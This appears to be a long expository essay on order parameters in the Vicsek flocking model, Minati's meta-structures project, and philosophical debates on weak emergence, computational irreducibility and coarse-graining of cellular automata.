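The longest-running dispute about an order parameter for flocks concerns the Vicsek model, which keeps Reynolds's alignment rule and drops separation and cohesion. In *Novel type of phase transition in a system of self-driven particles*, Vicsek, Czirók and colleagues (1995) placed particles moving at the same constant speed in a square box whose opposite edges join, so that a particle leaving on the right re-enters on the left. At each step, a particle takes the average heading of all particles within a distance of 1, including itself, then turns by a random angle between −η/2 and η/2, where η is the strength of the noise.

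With 300 particles, little noise and a box 25 units wide, the particles formed separate groups that moved in different directions. Each group was ordered, but the groups' headings could cancel out, giving the whole box a low polarisation. With the same number of particles and the same noise in a box only 5 units wide, nearly all the particles moved the same way.

Vicsek and colleagues then lowered the noise step by step in systems of 40 to 10,000 particles. Below a critical noise η_c, polarisation rose smoothly from near zero, roughly in proportion to (η_c − η)^0.45. Physicists call this a continuous phase transition, as opposed to a discontinuous one, in which polarisation would jump.

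Grégoire and Chaté (2004), in *Onset of collective and cohesive motion*, argued that the transition was discontinuous and looked smooth only because the systems were too small. They simulated boxes up to 1,024 units wide and examined how polarisation varied over time, as well as its average. Near the transition, it clustered around a high value and a low value, with little in between. To detect this, they used a quantity called the Binder cumulant, where the angle brackets mean averages over time:

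G = 1 − ⟨P⁴⟩ / (3⟨P²⟩²)

G is about 2/3 in a steadily ordered flock and 1/3 in a steadily disordered one. Suppose P is 0.6 for a fifth of the time and close to 0 for the rest. Its average is then 0.12, which describes neither state, and G is about −0.67. Grégoire and Chaté found that G became negative in large systems.

In a larger study, *Collective motion of self-propelled particles interacting without cohesion* (2007), Chaté, Ginelli and colleagues estimated how large a system has to be for the jump to show. With an average of two particles per unit of area and a speed of 0.5, the box had to be about 128 units wide and hold about 33,000 particles. At around the same size, dense bands of aligned particles also appeared and travelled through sparse surroundings. Particles moved together inside the bands and wandered at random between them. The researchers had to measure density and polarisation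 locally to describe this, because a single value for the whole box averages the two regions together.

Others continued to defend a continuous transition. *Phase transitions in swarming systems* (2009) reports one in systems of up to 131,044 particles. But Chaté and colleagues had found that the system size needed to reveal the jump rises steeply as the particles slow down, so even this many may not be enough. Their own evidence is also incomplete, because they confirmed the jump only for speeds down to about 0.05, and the 1995 simulations used 0.03.

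The view that the transition is discontinuous has since largely prevailed. The review *Interplay of sync and swarm* (2025) still describes the transition as continuous in the limit of zero speed. *Unifying Interpretations of Phase Transitions in the Vicsek Model* (Yu, Li and Xu, 2025) classifies it as discontinuous when driven by noise and continuous when driven by the average distance between particles.

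Two other recent studies show how the method can affect the apparent shape of the transition. *Generalized particle systems* (2026) ran a similar flocking rule with 256, 1,024 and 4,096 agents to test whether the transition became sharper in larger groups. The first test found the same steepness for all three sizes because the gaps between its few noise levels limited what it could measure. A later test with 21 noise levels and a different measure found signs of a transition but could not determine whether it was continuous. *Active-learning mapping of the Vicsek model phase diagram* (2026) trained a neural network to classify runs as disordered, banded or uniformly ordered. The classifications changed gradually with the noise, partly because the box was only 128 units wide and partly because neural networks interpolate smoothly between examples.

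Duan, Chaté and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed map so far in *Phase Diagram of the Two-Dimensional Vicsek Model*. They describe the change from disorder to uniform flocking as two steps, with a region of travelling bands in between. In boxes of 9,600 by 2,400 units, they found that this region has two parts, and in one of them large areas of uniform flock coexist with crossing bands. When the noise is strong, these areas disappear and re-form over very long periods, so how an observer classifies a single run can depend on when they look.

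Their companion paper, *Coexistence phase of the two-dimensional Vicsek model* (2026), includes a run that resembles the double mill. After 80 million steps, the particles had formed two wide lanes, with ten bands moving up one and thirteen moving down the other. Much of this order cancels out in the polarisation of the whole box. Only one of 24 runs from random starting positions ended this way.

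Duan and colleagues also tested how durable the ordered band patterns are. In a box of 38,400 by 9,600 units, they inserted a 32-by-5-unit block of particles facing against the flow. In both of the main band patterns they tested, the block grew into a front that kept spreading through the pattern. They conclude that in a large enough system, the region of bands must eventually become disordered, with bands colliding chaotically. In smaller boxes, the same patterns can stay ordered for tens of millions of steps.

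## What do counts of agents sharing a speed or direction show?

When particles travel in two opposing lanes, as in one of Duan and colleagues' runs, their headings mostly cancel out in the polarisation, but counting how many particles share each heading reveals two large groups. Minati based his meta-structures project on counts like these. He introduced the idea in 2008 and has developed it mainly with Ignazio Licata and Eliano Pessa. They hope to recognise collective behaviour from regularities in the counts over time, and eventually to start, change or preserve it by acting on those regularities.

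### Counts, shared values and regularities

At each step of a simulation, the observer counts the agents that have the same distance to their nearest neighbour, the same speed, the same direction, the same altitude or the same topological position. An agent's topological position is its place relative to the others, such as on the surface of the flock or at its centre. Values count as the same if they fall within a range the observer sets. These counts are Minati's mesoscopic variables. Several groups can exist at once, so each variable is usually a list. If four birds fly in one direction, two in a second and two in a third, the direction variable is (4, 2, 2).

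The count leaves out which direction the four birds are flying in. Minati records the shared values separately and calls the resulting series meta-elements. A meta-structure is a mathematical regularity in the counts, the shared values or both, such as a trend, a repeating cycle or a correlation. Here is an invented example with 30 birds:

| Tick | Birds sharing a speed | Speed they share (m/s) |
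|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 9 |
| 2 | 18 | 10 |
| 3 | 20 | 9 |
| 4 | 18 | 10 |

Both series repeat every two ticks, and fewer birds share a speed when that speed is higher. Either regularity could be part of a meta-structure.

A threshold alone does not determine which agents have the same speed. *Meta-Structures* (Minati, Licata and Pessa, 2013) gives an example with five agents moving at 3, 5, 1.5, 1.25 and 1 metres per second and a threshold of 0.25. It treats the last three speeds as equal, which gives a count of 3 and a shared value of 1.25, their average. But 1.5 and 1 differ by 0.5, twice the threshold, so those two agents belong in the same group only if the agent at 1.25, which is within the threshold of both, can link them. If such links are allowed, a long series of agents, each 0.25 metres per second faster than the last, would all count as having the same speed.

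### How the bins change the count

Grouping headings into bins avoids the linking problem but creates another. Suppose an observer treats headings in the same bin as equal, and eight birds have headings of 2, 8, 11, 14, 92, 95, 181 and 184 degrees.

| Bins | Groups | Largest group |
|---|---|---|
| 10° wide, starting at 0° | 2 and 8; 11 and 14; 92 and 95; 181 and 184 | 2 |
| 10° wide, starting at 5° | 8, 11 and 14; 181 and 184; the other three alone | 3 |
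| 20° wide, starting at 0° | 2, 8, 11 and 14; 92 and 95; 181 and 184 | 4 |

The birds are the same in every row. With 10-degree bins starting at 0, the birds at 2 and 8 degrees share a bin. The border at 10 degrees separates the birds at 8 and 11 degrees, although they are three degrees apart. The polarisation of the eight birds is 0.39 in all three cases, because computing it does not require bins.

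Wider bins contain more birds, but the observer learns less about the birds from the counts. A single bin of 360 degrees always contains all eight, whichever way they fly. Minati and Licata (2010) recognise this trade-off in *Meta-Structural properties in Collective Behaviours (2)* and suggest adjusting the thresholds until the counts are as significant as possible, but they don't give a formula for significance.

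An observer can judge a count by comparing it with chance. If eight birds choose their headings at random, at least two will share a 10-degree bin 57% of the time, so a largest group of two is no evidence of flocking. A group of three or more occurs about 4% of the time if the observer fixes the bins in advance, and about 10% of the time if the observer can shift them to get the largest group.

Fixed bins can even create a regularity. Suppose the eight birds all turn five degrees the same way at every tick. This has the same effect on the counts as shifting the bins by five degrees. With 10-degree bins, the largest group therefore alternates between 2 and 3 birds for as long as the turn continues. An observer looking for meta-structures would find a two-tick cycle, even though the angles between the birds never change.

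In *Tentative Guidelines for the Implementation of Meta-Structural and Network Software Models*, Minati (2016) proposes letting a clustering algorithm form the groups, such as k-means, which divides values into a chosen number of clusters so that the values in each are as close together as possible. The observer then takes the widest gap between two values in each cluster as its "virtual threshold". With three clusters, the eight headings split into groups of four, two and two, with virtual thresholds of 12, 3 and 3 degrees, and these results would stay the same if the whole flock turned.

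The observer now has to choose the number of clusters instead of the width of the bins. In the best division into three clusters, the largest group has 4 agents. With four clusters it has 3, and with five it has 2. Minati recommends standard tests for choosing the number, and they would favour three here because the gaps between the groups are wide. The tests would be less decisive if the headings were spread more evenly. Minati also wants the number of clusters fixed throughout a run to keep the counts comparable, which is a problem if a flock splits.

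### The on-off table

To keep track of individual agents, Minati uses a table with a row for each agent and a column for each property. An entry is 1 if the agent belongs to a group that shares the property at that moment and 0 if it does not. He calls this record the "mesoscopic general vector". Here is a small example with four agents at two successive ticks:

| Agent | Speed, tick 1 | Direction, tick 1 | Altitude, tick 1 | Speed, tick 2 | Direction, tick 2 | Altitude, tick 2 |
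|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Count** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Minati uses "continuity" for a set of measurements of which agents have which properties, and whether those patterns persist or recur. The measurements include the number of agents with several properties or none, how often a pattern repeats, and the distances between agents that share a property. In the example, A, B and C each have two properties at tick 1, and D has none. At tick 2, B and D have two each, and A and C have one each.

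"Diffusivity" describes how the properties spread through the group. The observer measures how many steps each agent takes to switch between 1 and 0, how long it takes until every agent has had a 1 at least once, and how often this happens. All four agents have had at least one property by tick 2, but agent C has not yet shared a speed with another agent, so it would take longer for every agent to have had a 1 in the speed column alone. Minati proposes continuity and diffusivity as necessary conditions for collective behaviour, but does not say how much of either a group must have.

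The counts in the example stay at 2 even though only agent A remains in the speed group. A group's entire membership can also change without affecting its count. Suppose four birds fly at 2, 8, 11 and 14 degrees while four others fly at 92, 95, 181 and 184, and later the two sets of birds exchange headings. With 20-degree bins, the largest group has four members and an average heading of 8.75 degrees both before and after the exchange. The mesoscopic variable and the meta-element are unchanged, although the group now consists of four different birds.

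A single on-off column for direction would also miss this exchange, because every bird belongs to some group at both times and scores 1. The 2016 guidelines avoid this by giving each group its own column. The column for the group near 9 degrees then changes from four 1s followed by four 0s to four 0s followed by four 1s.

The table can show order that polarisation does not. The six agents circling in formation have a polarisation of 0, and no two of them share a direction, but all six share a speed and a nearest-neighbour distance. But a shared speed is not always informative. In the Vicsek model, the microdynamic fixes every particle at the same constant speed, so the speed column contains only 1s whether or not the particles flock.

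### An index that is always 1

Minati (2009), in *The Meta-Structures Project*, suggests detecting collective behaviour by how interchangeable the agents are. He uses an index of "ergodicity" for this:

E = 1 / [1 + (x − y)²]

Here x is the average percentage of agents in some state, such as sharing a direction, and y is the average percentage of time that an agent spends in that state. When x and y are equal, E has its maximum of 1 and Minati calls the system ergodic. The idea is that if 15% of the agents are in the state at any moment, and each agent spends 15% of its time there, the agents are taking turns.

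But if both averages cover all the agents and the whole run, x and y must be equal, because each is the number of 1s in the on-off table divided by the number of entries. For example, the same four of eight birds might share a direction throughout the run, or the two halves of the flock might swap roles midway. In both cases x and y are 50% and E is 1, although the birds take turns only in the second.

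The index can vary if the observer restricts one of the averages, for example by following a single bird or by measuring x at a single moment. In the first flock, a bird that always belongs to the group has a y of 100%. The units then strongly affect the result. If x and y differ by ten percentage points, E is about 0.01 when the observer enters percentages and 0.99 when the observer enters fractions.

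### Separating emergence from self-organisation

Minati (2012), in *Approaches and principles of the Meta-Structures Project*, uses the on-off table to sort collective behaviour into four cases:

| | Shared values stay constant | Shared values change |
|---|---|---|
| **All agents have all the properties** | fixed | low variability |
| **Agents differ in their properties** | variable | high variability |

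A flock flying straight ahead in perfect unison belongs in the top left cell. If all its members speed up together, it belongs in the top right. Minati considers the meta-structures in the top row trivial and those in the bottom row non-trivial. A later version with seven cases, in Minati and Licata's *Emergence as Mesoscopic Coherence* (2013), allows for flocks in which a "significant percentage" of agents share a property.

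Agents moving at random would probably belong in the bottom right cell, because some will share a heading by chance, and these groups will keep changing members and headings. An observer therefore needs another regularity to tell a complicated flock from disorder.

Minati makes a related distinction between phase transition, self-organisation and emergence. All three involve changes of "structure", by which he means the rules of interaction together with their parameters:

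- In a **phase transition**, a group acquires a structure or changes to a new one, as when water freezes.
- In **self-organisation**, the structure keeps changing in a stable and predictable way. Minati's examples include laser light, undisturbed whirlpools and swarms that repeat the same movements.
- In **emergence**, the structure keeps changing irregularly but coherently, as in a flock that adapts to its surroundings. "Coherently" means that an observer with a suitable model continues to detect the same property.

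By this standard, a school of fish that mills steadily is self-organised, while one that keeps turning unpredictably but stays together is emergent. The glider gun in the Game of Life fires at regular intervals, so it would also be self-organised. Bedau does not make this distinction, because his definition depends on how an observer can derive a behaviour, not on whether the behaviour repeats.

Where the line falls can depend on how long the observer watches. A cycle of 10,000 steps will look irregular to someone who watches for 1,000. The idea of changing structures also needs interpretation in a simulation, where the microdynamic usually stays the same. Minati answers that different rules can take effect for different agents at different times. For example, one of Reynolds's boids may briefly stop steering towards its neighbours when it is about to hit something.

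### Constructivism and the comparison with synergetics

Minati says that observers invent the mesoscopic level of description, and that the level they choose reflects their interests, knowledge and purposes. He calls this constructivism and denies that it is relativism. Constructivists hold that people build knowledge with the concepts available to them instead of simply copying it from the world. Relativists also hold that no description is better than any other.

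Minati does not defend the distinction at length, but two parts of his approach support it. First, the observer's choice has limits. Minati and Licata argue that observers should extend the concepts they already use for individual behaviour. For example, they would describe a flock by its members' speed, direction and altitude, not by their age, colour, sex or weight. Second, once the observer has fixed the description, the data determine the results. With 20-degree bins starting at 0, the largest group among the eight headings is 4.

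This is enough to refute the view that any choice of description is acceptable, but it doesn't settle which of the three sets of bins to use. All three describe direction, so the advice to use familiar concepts doesn't favour any of them. The project's only other test is practical. Minati and Licata write in *Meta-Structures as MultiDynamics Systems Approach* that the purpose of mesoscopic descriptions is to allow interventions that change the properties of a group. For that purpose, a description would be better if it helped people make such changes.

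Minati compares his counts with the order parameters of synergetics, the physicist Hermann Haken's theory of how order forms in systems such as lasers. Near a critical point, most disturbances in such a system die out quickly, while one or a few grow. The short-lived disturbances come to depend on the growing ones, so the sizes of the growing ones are enough to describe the whole system. Haken called these sizes order parameters, and the dependence of the other disturbances on them the "slaving principle".

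Minati says that order parameters inspired his mesoscopic variables, but the observer finds the two in different ways. *Emergence as Mesoscopic Coherence* explains that in synergetics, the system's dynamics suggest the right variables. Minati and Licata use counts when a system's interactions change too quickly for its dynamics to suggest variables, or when too little is known about the system in advance. They first collect a long record of the system's behaviour, then look for suitable variables. They call this strategy "purely constructivist" because the observer decides which configurations carry information and which are noise.

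Haken's order parameters come with a mathematical explanation of why a few numbers are enough to describe the system, but nobody has given one for the number of birds that share a direction. However, an observer who uses the count need not decide beforehand which kind of order to look for, and so can detect two opposing lanes as easily as one flock. In *The Meta-Structures Project*, Minati lists the difference between a meta-structural property and an order parameter among the questions still to be explored.

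### Aims and results

Minati set out to prove two theorems about simulated collective behaviour, each with two parts:

- **Sufficiency:** if interacting agents adopt a meta-structure, they will behave collectively.
- **Necessity:** every simulated collective behaviour has at least one meta-structure at some suitable level of description.
- **Existence:** at a given level of description, every simulated collective behaviour has a meta-structure.
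- **Uniqueness:** under suitable boundary conditions, it has only one at that level.

Minati stated these as aims and did not prove them. Minati and Licata offered two propositions "to be demonstrated" when the project was complete. One was that every collective behaviour in space has meta-structural properties. In 2012, Minati left open whether a finite computation can decide if a group is behaving collectively.

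The theorems are hard to assess because almost any series of numbers has some mathematical regularity. Suppose eight agents interact too weakly to overcome the noise in their movements. If the observer puts all headings in a single 360-degree bin, the count is still always 8, which is a perfectly regular series. Sufficiency is therefore false unless the definition of a meta-structure excludes such regularities. Uniqueness is also hard to assess, because the 30 birds in the earlier example have both a repeating cycle and a correlation, and it is unclear whether these are two meta-structures or two parts of one.

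Minati also considers defining collective behaviour as behaviour that has meta-structures. Meta-structures would then be necessary and sufficient for collective behaviour by definition, so observing a flock could not confirm or refute this.

The project's experimental work has advanced slowly. In 2009 the simulation software was still under development, and in 2010 Minati and Licata were still drafting an experimental protocol. By 2013, Minati and colleagues had released a program that records the data needed to compute the counts, but they still described finding meta-structural properties as a possible future success. They also acknowledged that a simulation is a simplified test, because they expect the properties that interest them most to be irreducible to rules.

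The 2016 guidelines describe a simulator for three-dimensional flocks and list 21 kinds of meta-structural property "under research". Minati reports only one finding from the simulations, "tentative evidence" of scale invariance. In real starling flocks, scale invariance means that birds' movements are correlated over distances that grow with the size of the flock. Finding it in the simulations would suggest that the simulator is realistic, but scale invariance is not a meta-structure and does not test any of the theorems.

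The guidelines also contain a plan for the missing experiment. Minati suggests running 100 to 200 different simulations and computing seven statistics for each, such as the average distance between boids and the number of separate sub-flocks. A clustering algorithm would sort the runs into classes, and the researcher would check which meta-structural properties go with which class. If 21 independent properties each had a 5% chance of matching a class by luck, there would be a 66% chance of at least one such match. Researchers would therefore need to confirm any match on new runs and check that it disappears when the agents move at random.

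A stronger test would be to impose a meta-structure on agents moving at random and see whether they start to flock. Minati has proposed this since 2009. The 2016 guidelines suggest doing it indirectly, for example by adding obstacles that move in a coordinated way, but Minati does not report having tried it.

Minati and Pessa presented meta-structures again in a later book as a way to model coherence in emergent processes, and Minati's biography in *Theoretical Issues on Systems Science* lists them among his current research interests. If anyone has since proved the theorems or found a meta-structure that reliably separates flocks from disorder, the result is hard to find. The counts are useful for describing groups that polarisation hides by averaging over all agents, but there is no good evidence yet that regularities in the counts can identify collective behaviour in general.

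## Does weak emergence depend on who is looking?

Minati says that observers invent the level at which they describe a flock. Bedau wants weak emergence to be a fact about the system, whoever is looking at it. In *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?*, Bedau (2008) defends this view against people who think that weak emergence exists only in our minds. Some of them see this as a point in its favor, because it means that weak emergence certainly exists and that nobody has to accept any strange metaphysics to believe in it.

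### The causal web

By 2008 Bedau was describing weak emergence in terms of explanation. A property of the whole is weakly emergent if we can explain it from the parts, but only by following the causes one step at a time, which he calls "crawling the causal web", because no shorter explanation exists.

In the Game of Life the web is easy to map. A cell's state depends on nine cells at the previous tick, 25 two ticks back and 49 three ticks back. Crawling the web to explain why one cell is alive at tick 3 therefore means going through 83 earlier cell states, and at tick 1,000 it means going through about 1.3 billion. For a lone glider we can skip nearly all of them, because we know its four-tick cycle.

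Bedau considers three reasons for thinking that weak emergence is only in the mind. One is that emergence would be part of the world only if it involved irreducible downward causation. If a whole has no causal powers beyond those of its parts, calling it emergent might only mean that we find it hard to explain. Bedau answers that weak emergence is a feature of the web of causes connecting the parts. Only some of these webs have shortcuts through them, even though every link is an ordinary cause between neighbouring parts.

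This would not satisfy Wilson, who thinks that metaphysically emergent things must be distinct from their parts and have distinctive effects. But a fact about the whole can be independent of observers without making the whole distinct from its parts or giving it distinctive effects. For example, whether a number is prime does not depend on who is looking, but few people think that primes have causal powers.

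Another reason to think weak emergence depends on the observer is that people may call things emergent only because they don't yet know the explanation. Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, traces this idea to the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, who expected in 1948 that emergent phenomena would lose that status as science advanced. In the Game of Life, however, we already have an explanation of every pattern, though a very long one. Finding a shorter one would show only that we were wrong to call the pattern weakly emergent. The concept therefore doesn't depend on what we know, but we could still be mistaken in applying it to any particular pattern.

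The remaining reason is that "complex" may only mean complex for humans. A computer produced a proof of the four-colour theorem that people could work through in principle but not in practice. If weak emergence were like that, a more patient being would find less of it. But Bedau's standard is a "naturalistic epistemic agent", meaning any agent without magical abilities such as infinite storage. A faster agent would still have to trace the causal web step by step, as the Laplacian supercalculator would.

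Huneman's *Emergence Made Ontological?* (2008) supports Bedau's conclusion with a theorem by Buss, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis. The theorem concerns systems of many identical agents, each in one of several states. At every step, a global rule counts the agents in each state and sends them all the same signal, 0 or 1, which determines how they change. If the rule treats all states alike, such as "send 0 if every state has equally many agents, and 1 otherwise", an algorithm can predict the agents' future efficiently. For rules that single out a particular state, prediction is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Computer scientists believe that no efficient method exists for such problems.

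As Huneman says, the line between the two kinds of rule does not depend on human abilities. But that belief about PSPACE remains unproved. The theorem also concerns the prediction problem in general, so a particular run could still have a shortcut, as with the halting problem.

### Where does simulation end?

In *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, the philosopher Nora Berenstain borrows a comparison from fellow philosopher Alan Baker to explain how "derivable only by simulation" could be an objective property. An irrational number is one that nobody can write as a ratio of two whole numbers. This definition mentions something people do, but whether a number is irrational does not depend on anyone's skill at arithmetic.

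For this to work, "simulation" has to be about as clear as "ratio of two whole numbers", and Baker doubts that anyone has found a principled way to say what counts as one. A full simulation should leave nothing out, but what counts as full depends on the chosen parts and time steps. Someone simulating a school of fish could treat each fish as a part, or each muscle. Bedau accepts this kind of choice when he says that the line between micro and macro shifts with our interests.

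In Life the program fixes the parts and the ticks, but the observer still has some choice of description. A cell's state two ticks ahead depends on the five-by-five square around it, which has 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible arrangements. A program could store the resulting state for each arrangement and then jump two ticks at a time, without computing the odd-numbered ticks. We could call this a shortcut or a simulation with bigger steps.

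The R pentomino raises a different problem. Simulation alone cannot show that it stays bounded forever after tick 1,103, because that also requires reasoning about the patterns that remain. For the R pentomino to count as an example of weak emergence, Bedau's definition must mean that every derivation includes a simulation, not that simulation is enough by itself.

Some researchers have tried to make the boundary precise by defining computational irreducibility, the physicist Stephen Wolfram's term for a process whose outcome nobody can work out faster than by running it. The definition in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (Zwirn, 2013) requires that any method of computing the nth state follow approximately the same path as computing all the states before it. It also requires that no other method's effort grow more slowly as n increases. The two-tick program would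 probably count as a simulation by this standard. It does fewer updates, but the number still doubles when the run is twice as long, and it passes through half of the same states.

Tabatabaei Ghomi illustrates how effort grows using bacteria that double in number every generation, starting from one. Adding one new bacterium for each existing one takes 1,023 additions to reach generation ten. Doubling the total takes ten steps, and computing 2¹⁰ by repeated squaring takes four multiplications. However, growth rates only determine which method takes less effort in the long run. In one of his comparisons, adding bacteria one by one takes less effort than a clumsy version of the doubling method until about generation ten. So even a process that is irreducible in Zwirn's sense may have shortcuts over short periods.

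Researchers also disagree about whether irreducibility is objective. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, say irreducibility relates to both a system and a model of computation. *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) calls it "largely epistemological in nature". Zwirn also mentions work suggesting that irreducibility depends on how people represent a problem.

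### Degrees of emergence and random states

If the boundary is blurred, one remedy is to treat emergence as a matter of degree. The philosopher Paul Hovda proposed this in 2008, measuring the degree by the amount of simulation needed to derive a fact. Bedau calls this the most precise definition of amounts of weak emergence that he knows, although he doesn't commit to any measure. By Hovda's measure, the glider's return to its original shape after four ticks is slightly emergent, and the R pentomino's settling down is much more so.

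Hovda admitted that the amount "might be relative to a derivation system", because it depends on the formal language and on how one counts steps. Tabatabaei Ghomi concludes that the measured amount is partly a side effect of arbitrary choices. This is a serious problem for comparing a flock with a pattern in Life, because the two simulations have no common unit of effort. Comparisons within one simulation are safer. If two Life patterns take 100 and 1,000 ticks to settle, a program that advances two ticks per jump needs 50 and 500 jumps, so the second pattern still takes ten times as much work.

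Berenstain thinks Bedau's definition also wrongly counts some random-looking patterns as emergent. A cellular automaton, a grid of cells that follow a local rule, can turn an orderly starting pattern into a random-looking mess. If only a simulation can reveal that mess, it counts as weakly emergent, although nothing has organised itself. She therefore adds Dennett's test as a condition, so a macrostate must also be compressible.

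This condition excludes less than it seems to, because a random scatter of live cells can meet it with no pattern beyond low density. Berenstain sets no minimum amount of compression, and she accepts that any grid with more white cells than black ones is compressible. Listing every cell of a 100-by-100 grid takes 10,000 bits. If only 2.9% of the cells are alive, the density at which Schmickl's runs of Life usually ended, there are so few live cells that about 1,900 bits are enough to specify where they are, even if they are scattered at random.

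Judging patterns by compressibility also leaves a role for the observer. Dennett held that people with different purposes can tolerate different amounts of noise and so can recognise different patterns in the same data. To avoid this, Berenstain adds two requirements from the philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross. The first is that a real pattern must extend to cases nobody has observed yet. Many curves fit past share prices, for example, but few of them also fit future prices. The second is that a real pattern must not merely repeat or combine other patterns.

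She measures compressibility by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. The choice of programming language changes this length by at most a fixed amount. The difference is negligible for a long record of a simulation, but it could determine whether a small patch of cells counts as compressible.

Berenstain argues more broadly that a limit on every possible observer is a fact about the world. For example, Georg Cantor proved that the whole numbers cannot be paired off with the real numbers, so no observer could do it, however intelligent. The argument is persuasive where there is a proof, but for most individual patterns in Life, the only evidence is that attempts to find a shortcut have failed.

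### When a coarser description is predictable

The arguments so far take the property in question as given. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld investigated what happens when an observer changes the property by asking for less detail. They gave a fuller account in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006).

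They used Wolfram's 256 elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of cells that are black (1) or white (0), and a cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. There are eight possible neighbourhoods and two possible outcomes for each, which gives 2⁸ = 256 rules. Reading the eight outcomes as a binary number gives the rule's number. This is rule 146:

| Neighbourhood | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
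|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next colour | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Israeli and Goldenfeld divided the row into blocks of equal size and replaced each block with a single coarse cell. They then looked for a new rule, G, that would update the coarse cells correctly. If C is the coarse-graining and F is the original rule, the condition is:

C(F applied T times to X) = G(C(X))

For every starting row X, running the original automaton for T ticks and then coarse-graining must give exactly the same result as coarse-graining first and then applying G once. An observer with such a rule can throw away the microstate at the beginning and never need it again.

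For rule 146, they used blocks of three cells and made a coarse cell black only if all three cells were black. Three steps of rule 146 then correspond to one step of rule 128, which makes a cell black only if it and both its neighbours were black.

We can check this by working backwards. Under rule 146, three black cells in a row can come only from five black cells in a row. Suppose the first of the three came from the neighbourhood 100. The next neighbourhood would start with 00, so it would have to be 001 to produce a black cell, and the third would then start with 01, which never produces black. If the first cell came from 001 instead, the second neighbourhood would already start with 01. That leaves only 111. By the same reasoning, the five black cells came from seven, and the seven came from nine. A block is therefore solid black after three ticks exactly when it and both neighbouring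 blocks were solid black to begin with.

Rule 146 typically produces patterns that look random. If an observer changes cells in a block that isn't solid black before or after the change, the effects can spread along the row without limit, but they never appear in the coarse description. The coarse description also has a shortcut for predicting any future step, because a block is black after k coarse steps exactly when it and the k blocks on each side of it were black at the start.

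However, this description soon captures little activity. If every cell starts black or white with equal probability, an eighth of the blocks are solid black at first, but only one in 512 is after three ticks. The coarse row is then almost entirely white, while the individual cells are still active.

Rule 184, a simple model of traffic, has a more useful coarse-graining. Each black cell is a car that moves one cell to the right if that cell is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into pairs and recorded only the number of cars in each pair. These counts are enough to predict the counts two ticks later, and they distinguish empty road, moving traffic and jams.

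Some descriptions of the same road cannot be used to predict what happens next. Suppose an observer records only whether the left cell of each pair holds a car. A road with one car, in the left cell of a pair, then has the same record as a road with cars in both cells of that pair. After two ticks, the single car has reached the left cell of the next pair. On the other road, the front car moves freely but the rear car has to wait a tick, so the two cars end up in the right cells of the original pair and the next one. The two roads now have different records, so no rule that uses only the left cells could have predicted both.

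### How much the 240 successes show

Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules. They tried every way of mapping blocks of up to four cells onto two colours, which for four-cell blocks means 65,534 mappings. They also searched for coarse-grainings that merged as few block patterns as possible. The 16 rules they could not coarse-grain were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror-image or colour-swapped versions. They suspected that the cause was limited computing power and that larger blocks would work.

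Their successes include rule 110. Like Life, it is computationally universal, so no algorithm can answer every question about its long-term behaviour. But the sequence 01010 can occur only in rule 110's starting row. If an observer groups the cells into blocks of five and colours a coarse cell black only when its block is 01010, every coarse cell is white after the first step, which makes the description perfectly predictable but almost completely uninformative.

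A better example is a universal automaton with 14 cell states, designed by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik, who left part of its rule table undefined. Israeli and Goldenfeld filled the gaps by letting a cell keep its state. They then found a coarse description that has four states and never changes over time. This description shows three kinds of lasting structure and leaves out the more complicated activity.

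A universal system can still be predictable at a coarser level, because universality makes some questions about the system undecidable, but not all. To use rule 110 as a computer, someone has to encode the program and read the answer in the exact arrangement of the cells. A coarse description can put runs that end in "yes" and runs that end in "no" into the same class. In an artificial example that Israeli and Goldenfeld describe, each cell carries a letter that follows rule 110 and a digit that follows rule 128. An observer who reads only the digits can predict them easily, whatever the letters are computing.

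Some coarse-grainings preserve irreducibility. With blocks of six cells, rule 110 has 64 possible block patterns, and the physicists could merge two of them without losing any of the rule's long-term behaviour. The resulting automaton has 63 states and is as complex as the original. Tabatabaei Ghomi therefore goes too far in saying that irreducibility always disappears in a coarse-grained view.

The number of successes is also weaker evidence that complex systems are predictable than it might seem. In tests of 10,000 rules at a time, Israeli and Goldenfeld found that the share of rules with at least one impossible block approached 100% as the blocks became larger. Any such rule has a blank description like the one for rule 110. A predictable description of some kind is therefore easy to find, and it matters only if it includes something the observer wants to know.

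### Choosing the question

Tabatabaei Ghomi uses these results to pose a dilemma for Bedau. Irreducibility rules out only predictions that cover all cases at once, extend over unlimited time or are perfectly precise. If Bedau insists on perfect precision, every physical system becomes emergent, because nobody can predict any of them perfectly. If he accepts approximate predictions, irreducibility no longer guarantees that prediction is impossible, and the standard depends on what the observer considers good enough.

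Requiring exact prediction causes fewer problems in a simulation than in nature. A program has no measurement error, so the requirement is reasonable, and some properties meet it. For example, we can calculate exactly where a lone glider will be at tick 4,000 or how many cells are alive in Spreading Life. Weak emergence therefore does not become trivial in these systems.

Someone who accepts an approximate prediction is asking about a different property, such as the rough density of live cells in one of Schmickl's variants of Life instead of their exact pattern. Whether a property like "the density is between 50% and 60%" has a shortcut does not depend on who asks. But Tabatabaei Ghomi is right that we cannot infer from irreducibility alone which of these coarser properties have shortcuts, so researchers have to check them one at a time.

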